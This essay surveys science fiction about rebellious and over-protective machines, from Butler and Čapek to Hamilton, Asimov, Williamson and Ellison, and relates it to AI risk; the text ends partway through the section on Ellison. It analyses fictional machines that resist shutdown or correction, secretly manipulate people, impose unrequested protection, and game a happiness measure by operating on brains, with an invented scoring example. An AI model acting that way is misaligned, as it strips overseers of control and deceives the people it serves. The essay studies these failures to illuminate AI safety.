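# Rogue and over-protective machines in science fiction, 1926–1979, and their influence on ideas of AI risk

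## Machine revolts in early fiction, from Butler and Čapek to Hamilton's "The Metal Giants"

Science fiction stories about machines that escape human control are older than computers, and people still refer to them when discussing the dangers of artificial intelligence. Two terms recur in these discussions. A rogue AI is an artificial intelligence that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Loss of control is the state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off a system they built. The two usually occur together in fiction, but a disobedient machine may still have a working off switch, and people may find themselves unable to switch off a machine that has never disobeyed.

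Between 1926 and 1979 four works set out four separate ways of losing control.

| Work | Author | Date | How people lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Metal Giants" | Edmond Hamilton | 1926 | An artificial brain outgrows its maker, leaves while he is ill and builds an army |
| "With Folded Hands ..." | Jack Williamson | 1947 | Robots with orders to guard people from harm leave them no freedom |
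| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | Harlan Ellison | 1967 | A war computer wakes and hates the people who made it |
| *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* | James P. Hogan | 1979 | A computer network misreads an order; in a later test, a network fights for its own survival |

Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" is the plainest of these stories, a revolt from start to finish. The revolt plot was already old when he used it. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) had introduced the creature that turns on its maker, and by the 1920s Samuel Butler and Karel Čapek had extended the idea from one creature to whole populations.

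### Butler's successors and Čapek's workers

Butler was an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, and not yet a novelist, when he sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, in June 1863. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier. Butler's letter treated machinery as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever. In his account, usefulness to people determines which machines survive, as natural selection does for animals and plants. The watch, for example, descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction. People keep adding devices that let machines regulate themselves, and Butler expected this self-acting power to become for machines what intellect has been for people. He concluded that people are building their own successors.

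Butler pictured a fairly gentle future. Machines would keep people as people keep horses and dogs, and treat them well, because they would depend on people for fuel, repairs and, above all, making more machines. That dependence would end only if machines could reproduce on their own, which he thought remote, though he noted that people had an interest in bringing it about. He then called for "war to the death" against every machine. If people replied that this was impossible, he argued, that would show their servitude had already begun.

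In Butler's letter, people lose control through a long series of sensible improvements to their machines, each of which leaves them a little more dependent on the machines, although no machine disobeys anyone. Most later revolt stories treat loss of control more crudely.

It is hard to judge how seriously Butler meant this argument. In a footnote he gives the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as an example of a rudimentary organ, which seems playful. But he kept returning to the subject. In a later preface to *Erewhon*, he recalled writing a second newspaper article, which approached machines from a different angle and supplied several pages of the novel, and, in 1865, an enlarged version of the first letter. In *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller reaches a country whose people destroyed most of their machinery after a scholar persuaded them of much the same argument.

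Open revolt appeared in *R.U.R.*, a play that the Czech writer Karel Čapek published in 1920 and that gave English the word "robot". The play's robots are made in a factory from an artificial living substance, not metal. In the English version, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923), the factory's manager tells a visitor that the best worker is the cheapest one, so an engineer went through human anatomy and left out whatever does not help a worker work. He says that happiness and piano-playing were left out because a worker needs them no more than a gasoline motor needs ornaments.

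In the play, people lose control of the robots in stages, mostly through their own actions. American workmen riot and smash the robots that have replaced them, so other people give the robots guns. Governments then buy robots as soldiers. By the second act, a newspaper reports that robot troops, apparently obeying their commander, have killed more than seven hundred thousand citizens in occupied territory. Meanwhile Dr. Gall, who runs the factory's physiological department, has secretly altered the formula for a few hundred robots for Helena, the manager's wife, who wanted them to be more like human beings. The new robots feel pain and fear, and one of them, Radius, refuses to work and says, "I want to be master over people."

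Under the factory's rules, any robot that suffers such an attack goes to the stamping mill. Helena writes a note exempting Radius, and Gall warns her that this is dangerous but lets it pass. Outside the factory, the universities petition for lower production because human births have stopped, but the shareholders refuse, the governments want bigger armies and the manufacturers want more workers. Helena asks whether anyone has demanded a complete halt, and Gall answers that nobody has the courage, because the public would stone anyone who tried.

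The robots then organise and kill everyone on earth except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. But Helena has already burned the formula for making robots. According to the Seton Hill University page *RUR*, she hoped that stopping production would stop the economic and political collapse. The robots' leader dreams of thousands of mechanical mothers, but without the formula the robots will wear out and leave no successors. Čapek builds Butler's point about reproduction into the plot, since the robots still need people to make more robots.

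Čapek gives his rebellious robots a human-like motive, such as hatred, envy or revenge, and explains that Gall gave it to them. This makes *R.U.R.* more careful than its reputation as the original robot uprising suggests. The strongest part of the play is its account of shareholders, armies and customers who all prefer the next delivery of robots to a halt in production.

### "The Metal Giants"

Most of the American stories that followed appeared in pulp magazines, cheap fiction monthlies printed on rough wood-pulp paper. *Weird Tales* published horror and fantasy, along with some science fiction. *Amazing Stories*, usually credited as the first magazine devoted to science fiction, started in 1926. *Short Story Wednesday* (2024), from the book blog Small House of Everything, ranks Hamilton with E. E. Smith and Jack Williamson among the first major stars of American science fiction in the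 years after that launch. Hamilton was twenty-two when "The Metal Giants" came out in *Weird Tales* in December 1926, four months after his first published story.

*The Metal Giants* (Hamilton, 1926) begins when Detmold, a professor of electrochemistry, announces that he has made an artificial brain. The newspapers mock him, and three eminent scientists who come for a demonstration find him busy with a new idea and leave convinced that he is a fraud. Students unroll a banner at a football game demanding that the university fire him, and its president does so the next morning.

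Detmold believes that the nerves carry sensations to the brain as electrical vibrations, and that these vibrations produce consciousness by acting on the brain's substance. He has therefore built a metal brain whose atomic structure he thinks resembles that of a living one, and he feeds it current. It looks like a black egg ten inches long with a lens set in the top. When he shines a flashlight at the lens, a shutter clicks across it, and he takes this as proof of a mind. His one friend, a young English teacher named Lanier, asks what an intelligence with no soul to direct it might be like, but Detmold dismisses the question as theology.

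At this stage the brain is conscious only while a generator across the room is running, and Detmold ends the demonstration by snapping off the switches. Over the next three years he adds everything that makes the brain dangerous, working alone under a false name in a farmhouse near the steel town of Stockton, West Virginia. Hamilton tells this part through a diary that Lanier finds after the disaster. Detmold makes the brain larger and far more complex. He gives it two good eyes, then an ear, and after months of failures two flexible metal arms, which the brain can move by sending current through a chain of electromagnets. Then he finds a way to produce the vibrations inside the brain's own substance, so that it needs nothing from outside. He is so excited that the diary page is barely legible. He can no longer switch the brain off, but neither he nor the narrator remarks on this.

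He teaches the brain to read, beginning with children's picture books. It reads any scientific work attentively but rejects fiction and poetry. It does not respond to the messages he writes and holds up to it, so he stops trying to communicate and trains it to copy laboratory experiments instead. One day it completes an experiment that had baffled him and everyone else who had tried it, which he considers a complete success. By then he believes he has made a mind far greater than any human one, but he has no way to ask it a question or give it an instruction.

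Detmold then falls ill and spends more than a month in a Pittsburgh hospital, leaving the brain in a house full of tools. When he comes home it has gone, and he fears someone may have stolen it. After days of searching, he finds it running a factory in a clearing in the hills. It can now float a few inches above the ground. One machine sucks up earth, separates out the metal and pours it into moulds, and metal globes with six long arms fasten the castings together. The brain glides over, looks at him, and sprays a yellow gas that dissolves bone. The gas touches his left hand and leaves two fingers partly boneless. He stumbles home thinking only of the word "Frankenstein."

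Butler had thought that machines would depend on people until they could reproduce, and Čapek's robots die out because they lack the formula for making more. Hamilton's brain learns to make more machines in about a month, using stolen laboratory equipment. This is absurdly fast, but the order of events is plausible enough. The brain first becomes independent of outside power, then gains hands, then time unsupervised, and finally a supply of raw material that no person can cut off.

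The brain is also a more careful designer than Detmold. Its six-armed globes have no minds and carry out commands that Detmold thinks are sent by some form of radio. Its other servants, huge metal cylinders, do seem to have minds, but lesser ones that depend almost entirely on orders. Detmold notes somewhat bitterly that the brain has evidently avoided his own mistake by keeping its creations too weak to revolt. Mounted on jointed metal legs, the cylinders become the three-hundred-foot-tall giants of the title.

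In "The Metal Giants," a farmer sees one of the giants before the attack, and the press attributes his report to West Virginia moonshine. Twenty or more giants then surround Stockton at sunset. They spend most of an hour closing the ring, knocking down buildings and driving the people inward, before they gas the crowd and push the rubble over the dead. The government in Washington blames anarchists or foreign agents. Ten thousand soldiers wait near Wheeling for eighteen giants, and the gas kills nine-tenths of the soldiers before they see the enemy. Even then, according to the official dispatch, the government is still looking for the men it assumes are hiding inside the machines. Nobody in authority connects the giants with the artificial brain that every newspaper in the country had mocked four years earlier.

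Detmold stops the brain with its own equipment. He has examined the globes it left behind at its first camp and seen that they will act on any command in the right form. He apparently learns to send such commands, since he returns in the cabin of a giant wheel that, Lanier concludes, the captured globes have built for him. The wheel flattens one giant. A second seizes its spokes, plucks Detmold from the hub and throws him against a tree, killing him. The wheel, with nobody steering it, then topples onto both the giant and the brain. Every other giant in sight collapses at the same instant, since none of them can act without orders. Lanier gives Detmold full credit, but the outcome also depended on chance and on the brain's own precaution of making its servants too dependent to rebel, which left them useless without it. In the last scene, Lanier buries his friend and looks forward to the rebuilding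 of the town.

### What the brain wants

Hamilton describes the brain's abilities at length but says almost nothing about its purpose. According to the diary, love, hate, fear, joy and sorrow play no part in its reasoning, which rules out revenge as a motive. Detmold, frightened, guesses that a metal horde will conquer the earth and perhaps other planets, but the brain never communicates anything that would confirm this. Hamilton doesn't explain why the brain marks Stockton for destruction or why the giants have a roughly human shape, though he briefly raises the possibility of unconscious imitation.

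The brain might be acting from self-preservation, a system's tendency to prevent its own shutdown, either as a built-in drive or because it needs to keep running to reach its goal. It attacks Detmold once he has found the clearing, and it might regard a nearby town as the next threat. However, nothing in the text supports this reading over others, and a machine that only wanted safety could have stayed hidden in the hills, where it had gone unnoticed. Instead of a motive, Hamilton offers Lanier's warning about a brain without a soul. He treats it as obvious that great intelligence with no soul to govern it will set about destroying people, and the whole second half of the story rests on this assumption.

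The plot's source helps explain the gap. In *Dark Worlds Quarterly*, the pulp historian G. W. Thomas describes Hamilton's early invasion stories as "Wellsian", after H. G. Wells, and "The Metal Giants" fits the label closely. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898) already has towering machines on legs, poison gas, an army swept aside and an enemy that falls all at once through no military effort. The Martians invade because their own planet is dying and they need a new one. Hamilton kept the invasion but replaced the Martians with a laboratory creation, which has no such reason to invade.

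Probably few people have read the story. Small House of Everything lists a mimeographed pamphlet from 1932 or 1933, copied from a damaged magazine and missing about a page, then no other reprint until 1982, and a collected edition in 2009. The story is valuable because it shows what a young professional writer could sell in 1926 to readers who already knew the idea of a machine revolt.

Other magazine writers of those years stayed closer to Butler. S. Fowler Wright's "Automata", which *Weird Tales* printed in 1929, follows machines over a long period as they take over human work and finally replace humanity. Miles J. Breuer's "Paradise and Iron" (1930) shows comfortable, idle people on an island whose machines do all the work and no longer obey them. In both stories, people come to rely on the machines before the machines defeat them. Nobody relies on Hamilton's brain, and no factory or army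 has a stake in keeping it. Its maker could have ended the project at any time before he fell ill. The threat in "The Metal Giants" is therefore more sudden than in the other two stories, and it should have been far easier to prevent.

### Asimov's reply

By the end of the 1930s the rebellious robot was a stock figure, and some writers were tired of it. In 1940 Hamilton began a magazine series whose hero, Captain Future, had a loyal robot companion named Grag. Isaac Asimov, then a young chemist who wrote for *Astounding Science Fiction*, gave a more systematic answer. In his introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he complained about the endless tales in which a robot destroys its maker. He argued that because knives have hilts and stairs have banisters, a company that built robots would surely put safeguards in them too.

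Those safeguards are the Three Laws of Robotics, which Asimov first stated in full in "Runaround" (1942). Under the First Law, a robot must not harm people or, by doing nothing, let them come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey people unless that would break the First. Under the Third, it must protect itself unless that would break either of the other two.

The order of Asimov's Laws would prevent much of the violence in the earlier stories. Čapek's robot infantry fires on a crowd in Madrid because robots do as they are told. Asimov's robots must disobey an order that would injure someone. Under the same rules, Radius could not seek mastery by violence, and a robot that ranks its own survival last has no grounds for resisting the people who come to switch it off. The Laws depend on a manufacturer being able to build a lasting rule into a mind. Asimov's robots have "positronic" brains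 that make this possible, but these are as fictional as Detmold's vibrating metal. Detmold could not get his machine to answer a written note, let alone install a prohibition in it. Asimov responded to the revolt story by supposing that its hardest problem had already been solved, and then asking what might still go wrong.

In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury need selenium to repair the equipment that keeps them alive. They send a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool, but he does not come back, and they find him circling it. One of the engineers had given the order casually, so the Second Law, which requires obedience, affects Speedy only weakly. The manufacturer had also strengthened the Third Law, which requires self-preservation, because this model was expensive. The danger grows as Speedy nears the pool, so he advances when he is far away, retreats when he is close, and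 circles at the distance where the two laws balance. The engineers use chemicals to increase the danger, but this only moves him to a different circle. Finally, one of them walks out into heat that will kill him, and Speedy comes to his rescue because the First Law outranks the others.

Asimov treats the Laws as pressures of varying strength, a detail that is essential to the plot but often missing from summaries. If the ranking were strict, any order would override self-preservation and Speedy would have walked into the pool. Instead, a carelessly given order and a cautious engineering decision can cancel out, even though neither the man who gave the order nor the robot's designers did anything unreasonable.

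In "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot discovers that the truth hurts people's feelings. It interprets "harm" to include hurt feelings, so it tells everyone what they want to hear, with miserable results. The robot has no grudge and breaks no rule, but its objective is misspecified, meaning that the wording of the goal leaves out something its designers cared about, so fulfilling it does harm.

Asimov generally kept such failures small. One robot misbehaves, and an expert works out why, usually in time. But the First Law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm, and it doesn't specify how much protection is enough or whether people may refuse it. In 1947 Williamson, a friend of Hamilton's for twenty years, gave the same duty to robots that no expert could stop.

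## Robots that protect people out of their freedom in Williamson's "With Folded Hands"

Williamson's novelette appeared in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, the magazine that had printed most of Asimov's robot stories. A line under the title reveals the plot: "To serve and obey mankind was good; to protect—was to destroy!" Its robots, the humanoids, are small, black and graceful, with blind steel eyes, and one central machine directs them all. They follow a single rule, the Prime Directive: "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Star Trek later made the term famous, but *"With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson* (2021), a post on the book blog Schlock Value, cites an encyclopedia of science fiction in crediting Williamson with the genre's first use of it.

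Most people would want a machine to do all three things in the Prime Directive. But the directive includes no right to refuse protection and doesn't rank the three duties, so its wording doesn't determine what happens when a person orders a robot to let him take a risk. This makes the directive a misspecified objective, like the rule against harm in "Liar!".

### From a free trial to brain surgery

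Underhill sells household androids in the small town of Two Rivers, and he is behind on his payments to the bank. His own android clears away a dinner that nobody has eaten and stops only when he repeats a command slowly and at the right pitch. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a gleaming new shop on a block that was vacant the week before. A humanoid inside greets him by name and offers a free trial at his house. Its booklet shows a woman leaving her stove, her typewriter and her factory machine to humanoids.

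So far, everything the humanoids do can be described as serving. Underhill can refuse the trial, but his refusal has little effect, because the humanoids are sending a unit to every home in the city and expect most people to want to keep it. He also has nobody to argue with, since the shop employs no people and the company behind it comes from Wing IV, a planet 109 light-years away.

The next morning a humanoid explains that the robots are the senses and limbs of one great brain on Wing IV. They run on rhodomagnetics, a fictional force whose signals travel instantly and fade in proportion to distance. At ten times the distance, a tenth of the strength remains, while an ordinary radio signal would keep only a hundredth of its power. One machine can therefore run robots on many planets, and smashing one of them in Two Rivers would achieve nothing. Underhill sees this, though he badly wants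 to hit the one in his office.

The humanoid asks him to sign over his property to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for service. He answers that he would rather run his own business and take care of himself. The humanoid tells him that this is impossible under the Prime Directive because people no longer need to care for themselves. By now the humanoids have expanded the meaning of "serve" from doing what a person asks to doing everything the person used to do.

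Nobody forces Underhill to sign, but his business collapses within a day. One of his salesmen quits because a humanoid has told him he no longer needs to work. A customer wants her money back for an android she bought the week before. The bank, where the Institute has made a very large deposit, refuses Underhill another loan and threatens him with bankruptcy. Two humanoids deliver his next shipment because the owners of the trucking company have already signed. A humanoid had invited him to consult a lawyer, but that evening he hears that lawyers in the capital are going out of business too. Each step appears to be legal. Anyone trying to reverse them would have to rebuild firms, banks and law offices from nothing, in competition with free labour.

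Underhill drives home in a fury and goes through a stop light, and a humanoid that is "temporarily" helping the police catches up with him. It doesn't fine him, because its function is not to punish. It says that driving is much too dangerous for people, that every car will soon have a humanoid driver, and that police will be unnecessary once every person is "completely supervised". The humanoids base this on their directive to "guard men from harm", which sets no minimum level of risk. They later forbid anything that might hurt anyone, and they prevent suicide.

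The word "obey" in the humanoids' directive should protect Underhill, but it does so only in small matters. When he shouts at the humanoid in his office to get out, it finishes its business and goes. But the humanoids won't obey an order to let him drive, because that would expose him to harm. They put guarding him first, although the directive's wording doesn't rank guarding above obeying. They also already do the work of the police who might have enforced a human law against them.

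People who are forbidden to do anything risky and have no work become miserable. The humanoids have promised happiness as well as safety, so they operate on the brains of people who cannot adjust. American surgeons were performing lobotomies on psychiatric patients in 1947, so Williamson's readers would have recognised the procedure. Earlier in the story, a humanoid assures Underhill that they cannot injure anyone except to prevent a greater injury to someone else. Brain surgery on an unhappy man protects nobody else, so the humanoids must regard it as treatment. After surgery, the people most likely to want the Prime Directive changed no longer mind it.

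According to the book blog Adventures Fantastic, the humanoids consider only physical harm and ignore the psychological harm of too much protection. That fits the ban on driving but not the surgery, because the humanoids do notice unhappiness and count it as harm. They look for its cause in the person's brain, never in their own rules.

The last stage is an attack on the central machine. Underhill's wife, Aurora, has taken in a sick old lodger named Sledge, who turns out to be the humanoids' inventor. Sixty years earlier, on Wing IV, he discovered rhodomagnetics, which led to a war that destroyed his planet. In his grief he built robots to keep people from harming one another, and he made them proof against human interference so that no general could turn them into an army. He then found that he could not change them either, and he has been running from them for nearly fifty years.

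From the apartment over Underhill's garage, Sledge and Underhill aim a rhodomagnetic beam at Wing IV, but it fails. The humanoids' directive to "guard men from harm" also requires them to defend the central machine, because they could guard nobody without it. They preserve themselves to serve their goal, not because they fear death. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who wakes cheerful and remembers nothing of his invention, and they explain that he had a brain tumour. Underhill quickly says that he is perfectly happy and needs no operation. A humanoid drives him home, and he sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

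### A misspecified objective in numbers

An example with invented figures shows how rewording a goal leads to different policies. Suppose that each year kite-flying causes 1 injury per 1,000 people, cycling 10 and rock climbing 100. A guardian machine can permit or ban each activity, and it picks the policy with the highest score.

If the guardian's only goal is to minimise injuries, its score is minus the number of injuries. Banning all three activities scores 0 and any other choice scores less, so the guardian bans even kites. How much people enjoy kites makes no difference, because enjoyment isn't part of the score.

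Now suppose the guardian's designers decide that the freedom to choose an activity is worth as much as avoiding 20 injuries. The guardian then permits any activity that causes fewer than 20 injuries, so it allows kites and cycling but not climbing. Its score is 40 for the two free choices minus 11 for the injuries, or 29.

The value of choosing is hard to observe, so the designers might use reported happiness instead. They tell the guardian to add 20 points for each activity if people say they are happy with how it is arranged. They also allow it to alter brains. If the surgery itself injures no one, the scores are as follows.

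| Policy | Injuries only | Injuries and freedom to choose | Injuries and reported happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permit kites | −1 | 19 | 19 |
| Permit kites and cycling | −11 | 29 | 29 |
| Permit everything | −111 | −51 | −51 |
| Ban everything and operate | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Before surgery, people are happy only with activities they may choose, so reported happiness gives the same scores as freedom to choose and seems a harmless substitute for it. After surgery, the scores differ because everyone reports being happy about all three bans. This earns 60 points with no injuries, and the policy stays ahead unless the operations cause more than 31 injuries a year. The designers added happiness to make the guardian kinder, but this gave it a reason to operate on people that it didn't have when it counted only injuries.

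In his last words to the humanoids, Underhill says he is happy. He isn't, but he has seen what happens to people who admit they are unhappy. A guardian that relies on people's reports of happiness can improve those reports by frightening them, even unintentionally, and this is easier than making them happy.

The figure of 20 is also a problem because people disagree about what the number should be. The guardian would ban cycling at 5 and permit climbing at 150. A devoted climber might value climbing at 500 but would lose it at either 5 or 20. With one number for everybody, even a better-worded Prime Directive would impose somebody's answer on people who had reason to reject it.

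### Asimov's First Law and "The Evitable Conflict"

Asimov's First Law raises the same problem, because it says a robot must not, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm" (quoted in *Robert Silverberg's Reflections*, 2015). Without this clause, a robot could stand by while someone drowned. But people come to harm all the time through cars, ladders and cigarettes, and a robot that took the clause literally would have to stop people from using them. The Three Laws also explicitly rank obedience below protecting people, which is the ranking Williamson's humanoids apply.

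Asimov had already addressed this difficulty in "Little Lost Robot", which *Astounding* printed four months before "With Folded Hands ...". Men at a space station work near radiation that is safe for short periods, but the robots keep rushing in to save them. The managers order a few robots whose First Law lacks the inaction clause. Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, is appalled, and points out that such a robot could drop a heavy weight over a man, knowing it was able to catch it, and then decide not to. Removing the clause stops robots from interfering with reasonable work but also makes it possible for them to kill.

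In most of Asimov's stories the clause does little damage, because his robots react only weakly to slight dangers. They also have separate brains, so one robot's mistake doesn't spread to the others. Williamson's humanoids share a single brain and react to slight dangers as strongly as to serious ones.

Williamson very probably knew Asimov's Laws, since the two men wrote for the same magazine under the same editor, and his story can be read as an answer to Asimov's. Stoddard's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* uses it to illustrate how science fiction writers comment on one another's stories. The essay was written for the libertarian Prometheus Awards, which gave the novelette their Hall of Fame prize in 2018. But when Williamson explained the story's origin decades later, he traced it to an abandoned story of his own and did not mention Asimov.

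Asimov came closest to Williamson's subject in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*. Four computers called the Machines plan the world's economy, and war and unemployment have ended. Then small errors appear. A steel company overproduces, a canal falls behind schedule, and a mercury mine's output drops. Stephen Byerley, who coordinates the world's regional governments, suspects that members of an anti-robot society are trying to discredit the Machines by disregarding their advice.

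Susan Calvin agrees about the disobedience but explains the errors differently. The Machines expect people to disobey and allow for it. They have also extended the First Law from individuals to humanity as a whole. If humanity would suffer without them, their first duty is to preserve themselves, so they arrange slight business failures that move their opponents out of important jobs. They keep this secret because people would be hurt to learn that they were no longer in charge. Byerley calls it horrible. Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, because people can now avoid all conflicts, although they can no longer avoid the Machines.

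People have lost control in both stories. The Machines are gentler because they interfere as little as they can and consider how people feel about being ruled. They deceive people to protect their belief that they are free to choose. They leave Byerley in office and let people disagree with them, which is far more pleasant than life in Two Rivers. But Asimov's hopeful ending depends on the Machines being right about what is good for humanity, and Calvin admits that people can no longer know whether they are. She trusts the Machines because she trusts the First Law, as Sledge once trusted the Prime Directive.

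### Forster and the danger of dependence

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people lose control of a machine that has no plan for them. They live underground, each alone in a small room, and the Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation at the press of a button. Over generations they forget how it works and come to worship it. Then it begins to break down. Complaints about the music go to a committee, which can do nothing, and people get used to the faults. When the Machine stops, everyone who depends on it dies.

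Williamson's humanoids take away people's freedom by working as designed, whereas Forster's machine kills people by failing. Switching off the humanoids in their first week would have saved Two Rivers, but switching off Forster's machine would have killed everyone in the underground city. The first danger can also lead to the second. If Sledge's beam had worked, every planet under the humanoids would have lost its drivers, doctors and cooks at the same instant. Underhill's generation could have managed because people still had practical skills, such as Underhill's ability to mend a screen door. Planets that had lived under the humanoids for decades might have had nobody left who could grow food. The longer a machine does everything for people, the more harm they do by switching it off, which strengthens the case for leaving it on.

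### Williamson's explanation of the story

Williamson described the story's origins to the critic Larry McCaffery in the mid-1980s, in conversations published as *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991). Williamson wrote "With Folded Hands" just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made people wonder whether well-meant inventions might end in disaster. The immediate source was a fragment about an astronaut whose robot companion could stand heat, radiation and gravity that he could not. It made Williamson think about how inferior people are to machines in many ways, and he wrote in his notes that "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive".

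The atomic bomb clearly influenced the story. Sledge's rhodomagnetic waves can split the nuclei of most heavy atoms, his discovery destroys a planet, and the humanoids run on fission power. Underhill had wanted to build fission power plants before he took over his father-in-law's business. Sledge resembles a weapons scientist who tries to make amends with a second invention, the humanoids, but makes them impossible to recall.

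Much later, looking back at the story, Williamson found another source in his early childhood. He spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of northern Mexico, in a house with curtains for doors. His mother was afraid of scorpions, mountain lions, kidnappers and the bulls that fought outside, and she kept him too long in a crib his father had built. He called it a "psychological prison". He could not hate the people who frustrated him, because he loved them, and he said the experience had left him with a deep distrust of benevolent protection.

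The account of the crib is persuasive about the story's mood, but it is weaker evidence of how the story came about. Williamson gave it about forty years later, in reply to a question in which McCaffery had already suggested a child rebelling against a protective mother. Williamson had also spent two years in psychoanalysis and still considered himself a Freudian. The account does explain a feature that a story about the bomb alone would lack, which is that the protector is right about the dangers. There were scorpions on the mud floor, and his mother was right about each danger she named. The humanoids are right too, since cars do kill people, and Underhill had just driven through a stop light.

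McCaffery suggested that the humanoids could stand for any protection that becomes restrictive, even a seat belt, and Williamson agreed. But Williamson also told McCaffery that total freedom could be as destructive as total control. In the story, he attacks protection that nobody can decline, an objection that still allows for many ordinary safety rules.

### Whether the humanoids lose in the sequel

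Williamson wrote the novelette without consulting Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, who liked it and bought it. Campbell then proposed a sequel about extraordinary mental powers. He was interested in Joseph Rhine's search for evidence of telepathy and similar abilities at Duke University. Williamson read some of Rhine's books and told McCaffery that they had halfway persuaded him for a few days. The sequel ran in *Astounding* from March to May 1948 as "And Searching Mind", and Simon & Schuster published it as *The Humanoids* in 1949, according to Tangent Online's *Dimension X*, an article about the novelette's 1950 radio version.

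In this novel, Clay Forester, a physicist on another planet, runs a secret weapons project until the humanoids arrive and stop his research as too dangerous. They forbid alcohol, tobacco and driving, and when his wife complains of boredom, they give her a drug that wipes her memory. Forester joins a small group of rebels who can move objects with their minds or travel instantly between planets. He and a young girl named Jane Carter set out for Wing IV to change the Prime Directive. People do not defeat the humanoids with their mental powers, although some summaries say they do.

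They fail completely. Forester's former clerk, Ironsmith, has been helping the humanoids build a second brain that can also use mental forces. Forester finds that he cannot use his new powers for destruction. The inventor, whom the novel renames Mansfield, calmly defends his creation to him. The humanoids then brainwash Forester, and he wakes thirty years later feeling grateful. Jane is leaving to choose planets in the Andromeda galaxy for people and humanoids to settle.

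The mistaken summaries may come from the interview. McCaffery asked whether Campbell had inspired the robots' defeat by psychic powers, and Williamson answered "Yes" but then described a different ending. He had planned for the humanoids to learn the mental powers themselves and use them to brainwash everyone. The last pages would be a tragedy told by people who wrongly believed they were happy.

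Readers can also take the ending of *The Humanoids* as hopeful. Kirkus Reviews contrasts the novelette's chilling conclusion with the novel, which "puts a more hopeful complexion on matters". On this reading, Mansfield is right. The humanoids restrain people who would otherwise blow up their planets, the treatment cures Forester of his hatred, and humanity goes on to develop its mental powers in peace. Ironsmith's decision to side with the humanoids without being forced supports this reading.

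Forester's gratitude doesn't show whether the humanoids cured him or merely subdued him, because he would feel grateful either way. The tragic reading is somewhat stronger because they treat him by force after he has resisted them for the whole novel, and it is the reading Williamson intended. Williamson conceded that he had not made this clear. He had seen reviews from about fifty newspapers, and no two reviewers had understood the ending in the same way. He tried an alternative in *The Humanoid Touch* (1980).

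Williamson was happier with the novelette, which he told McCaffery had come out exactly as he wanted. In a 2024 column for *Asimov's Science Fiction*, Silverberg called it "probably the best story ever written about robots". Silverberg suggested that Optimus, the human-shaped robot Tesla is developing, is a real version of the humanoids, including their worst drawbacks. Optimus is also pitched as a tireless helper for the home, but a household robot that stopped when its owner told it to would pose none of the danger in the story.

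### Where the fault lies

A design that is safe only if its author has thought of everything is a bad design. A Prime Directive that included respect for people's choices would have let Underhill keep his car and his business. But Sledge was an able scientist with the best of motives, and he had just seen what happens when people are left to themselves. If he got the wording wrong, others probably would too, and the invented example shows how a well-meant correction can make matters worse.

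The Prime Directive is also irrevocable, so any mistake in it is permanent. In the invented example, a guardian that counts only injuries leaves people 29 points a year worse off than the better rule would. If they can change the rule after a year, they lose only those 29 points, but otherwise the loss recurs every year for as long as the guardian lasts.

Sledge locked the Directive because whoever could rewrite it would command an obedient force on every planet, and he had watched a war destroy his own. Any means of correcting the humanoids could also have been used to seize control of them. He could have required many people to agree to any change, or limited what the humanoids could do, but he trusted nobody, including himself, to change the Directive.

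Leaving out the lock might not have been enough either. A guardian that counts only injuries can predict that people, once back in charge, will permit kites and cycling, and that 11 more of them will be hurt each year. By its own measure, handing back control is a harm it should prevent. A guardian with that goal, if capable enough, would therefore resist correction even if its designer had never told it to. The designer has to make the guardian correctable from the start and give correction priority over the goal.

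More practically, surrendering all power to one system leaves people unable to resist it. If the humanoids had only driven taxis, their excessive caution would have been a nuisance, and passengers could have walked. In Two Rivers they also take over the shops, the deliveries and much of the police work, until no independent group has the means to resist. The town never decides to hand over this power. Households accept free help one at a time, and most people are pleased with it. Preventing this would have meant stopping people from accepting a service they wanted, which is a mild form of what the humanoids do.

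Of the three faults, irrevocability did the most damage. Bad wording was likely from the start, and people could have lived with powerful robots as long as they could change the robots' instructions. Sledge recognised his mistake fairly early, since he fled Wing IV about ten years after his discovery. If he had kept a way to amend the Prime Directive, he could have corrected it decades before the humanoids reached Two Rivers.

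## A war computer that hates its makers in Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream"

The computer in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" works for the generals from the start, whereas Sledge designed the humanoids so that no general could turn them into an army. The story first appeared in the March 1967 issue of *If*, a science fiction monthly that sold about 64,000 copies. The magazine's editor, Frederik Pohl, wanted to fit as many recent Hugo Award winners as he could into one issue. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on the award each year, and Ellison won it again in 1968 with this story.

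Ellison took the title from a caption that his friend William Rotsler had written for a cartoon of a rag doll with no mouth. Pohl toned down the narrator's curses and cut some sexual details, which later editions restored. According to the bibliography published by Locus, a science fiction trade magazine, Pyramid Books made the story the title piece of a collection in April 1967. Despite his complaints about robot revolts, Asimov later helped edit *Machines That Think* (1984), an anthology that includes Ellison's story.

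### How AM takes power

The narrator, Ted, is one of the last five people alive. They have spent 109 years inside AM, a computer whose caverns and corridors run through the whole planet. AM has just blinded one of them, Benny, for trying to escape. To calm him, another prisoner, Gorrister, tells AM's history by a campfire. His account, which he has given a thousand times before, is only a few sentences long.

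In Gorrister's account, the Cold War became a third world war so long and complicated that governments needed computers to run it. China, Russia and the United States each sank shafts and began building an AM, adding parts until the machines had honeycombed the earth. Then one day AM "woke up and knew who he was", linked itself together and began feeding out "all the killing data" until everyone except the five was dead. Ellison doesn't explain what made the machine conscious or say which country's computer woke first, although some summaries name the American one.

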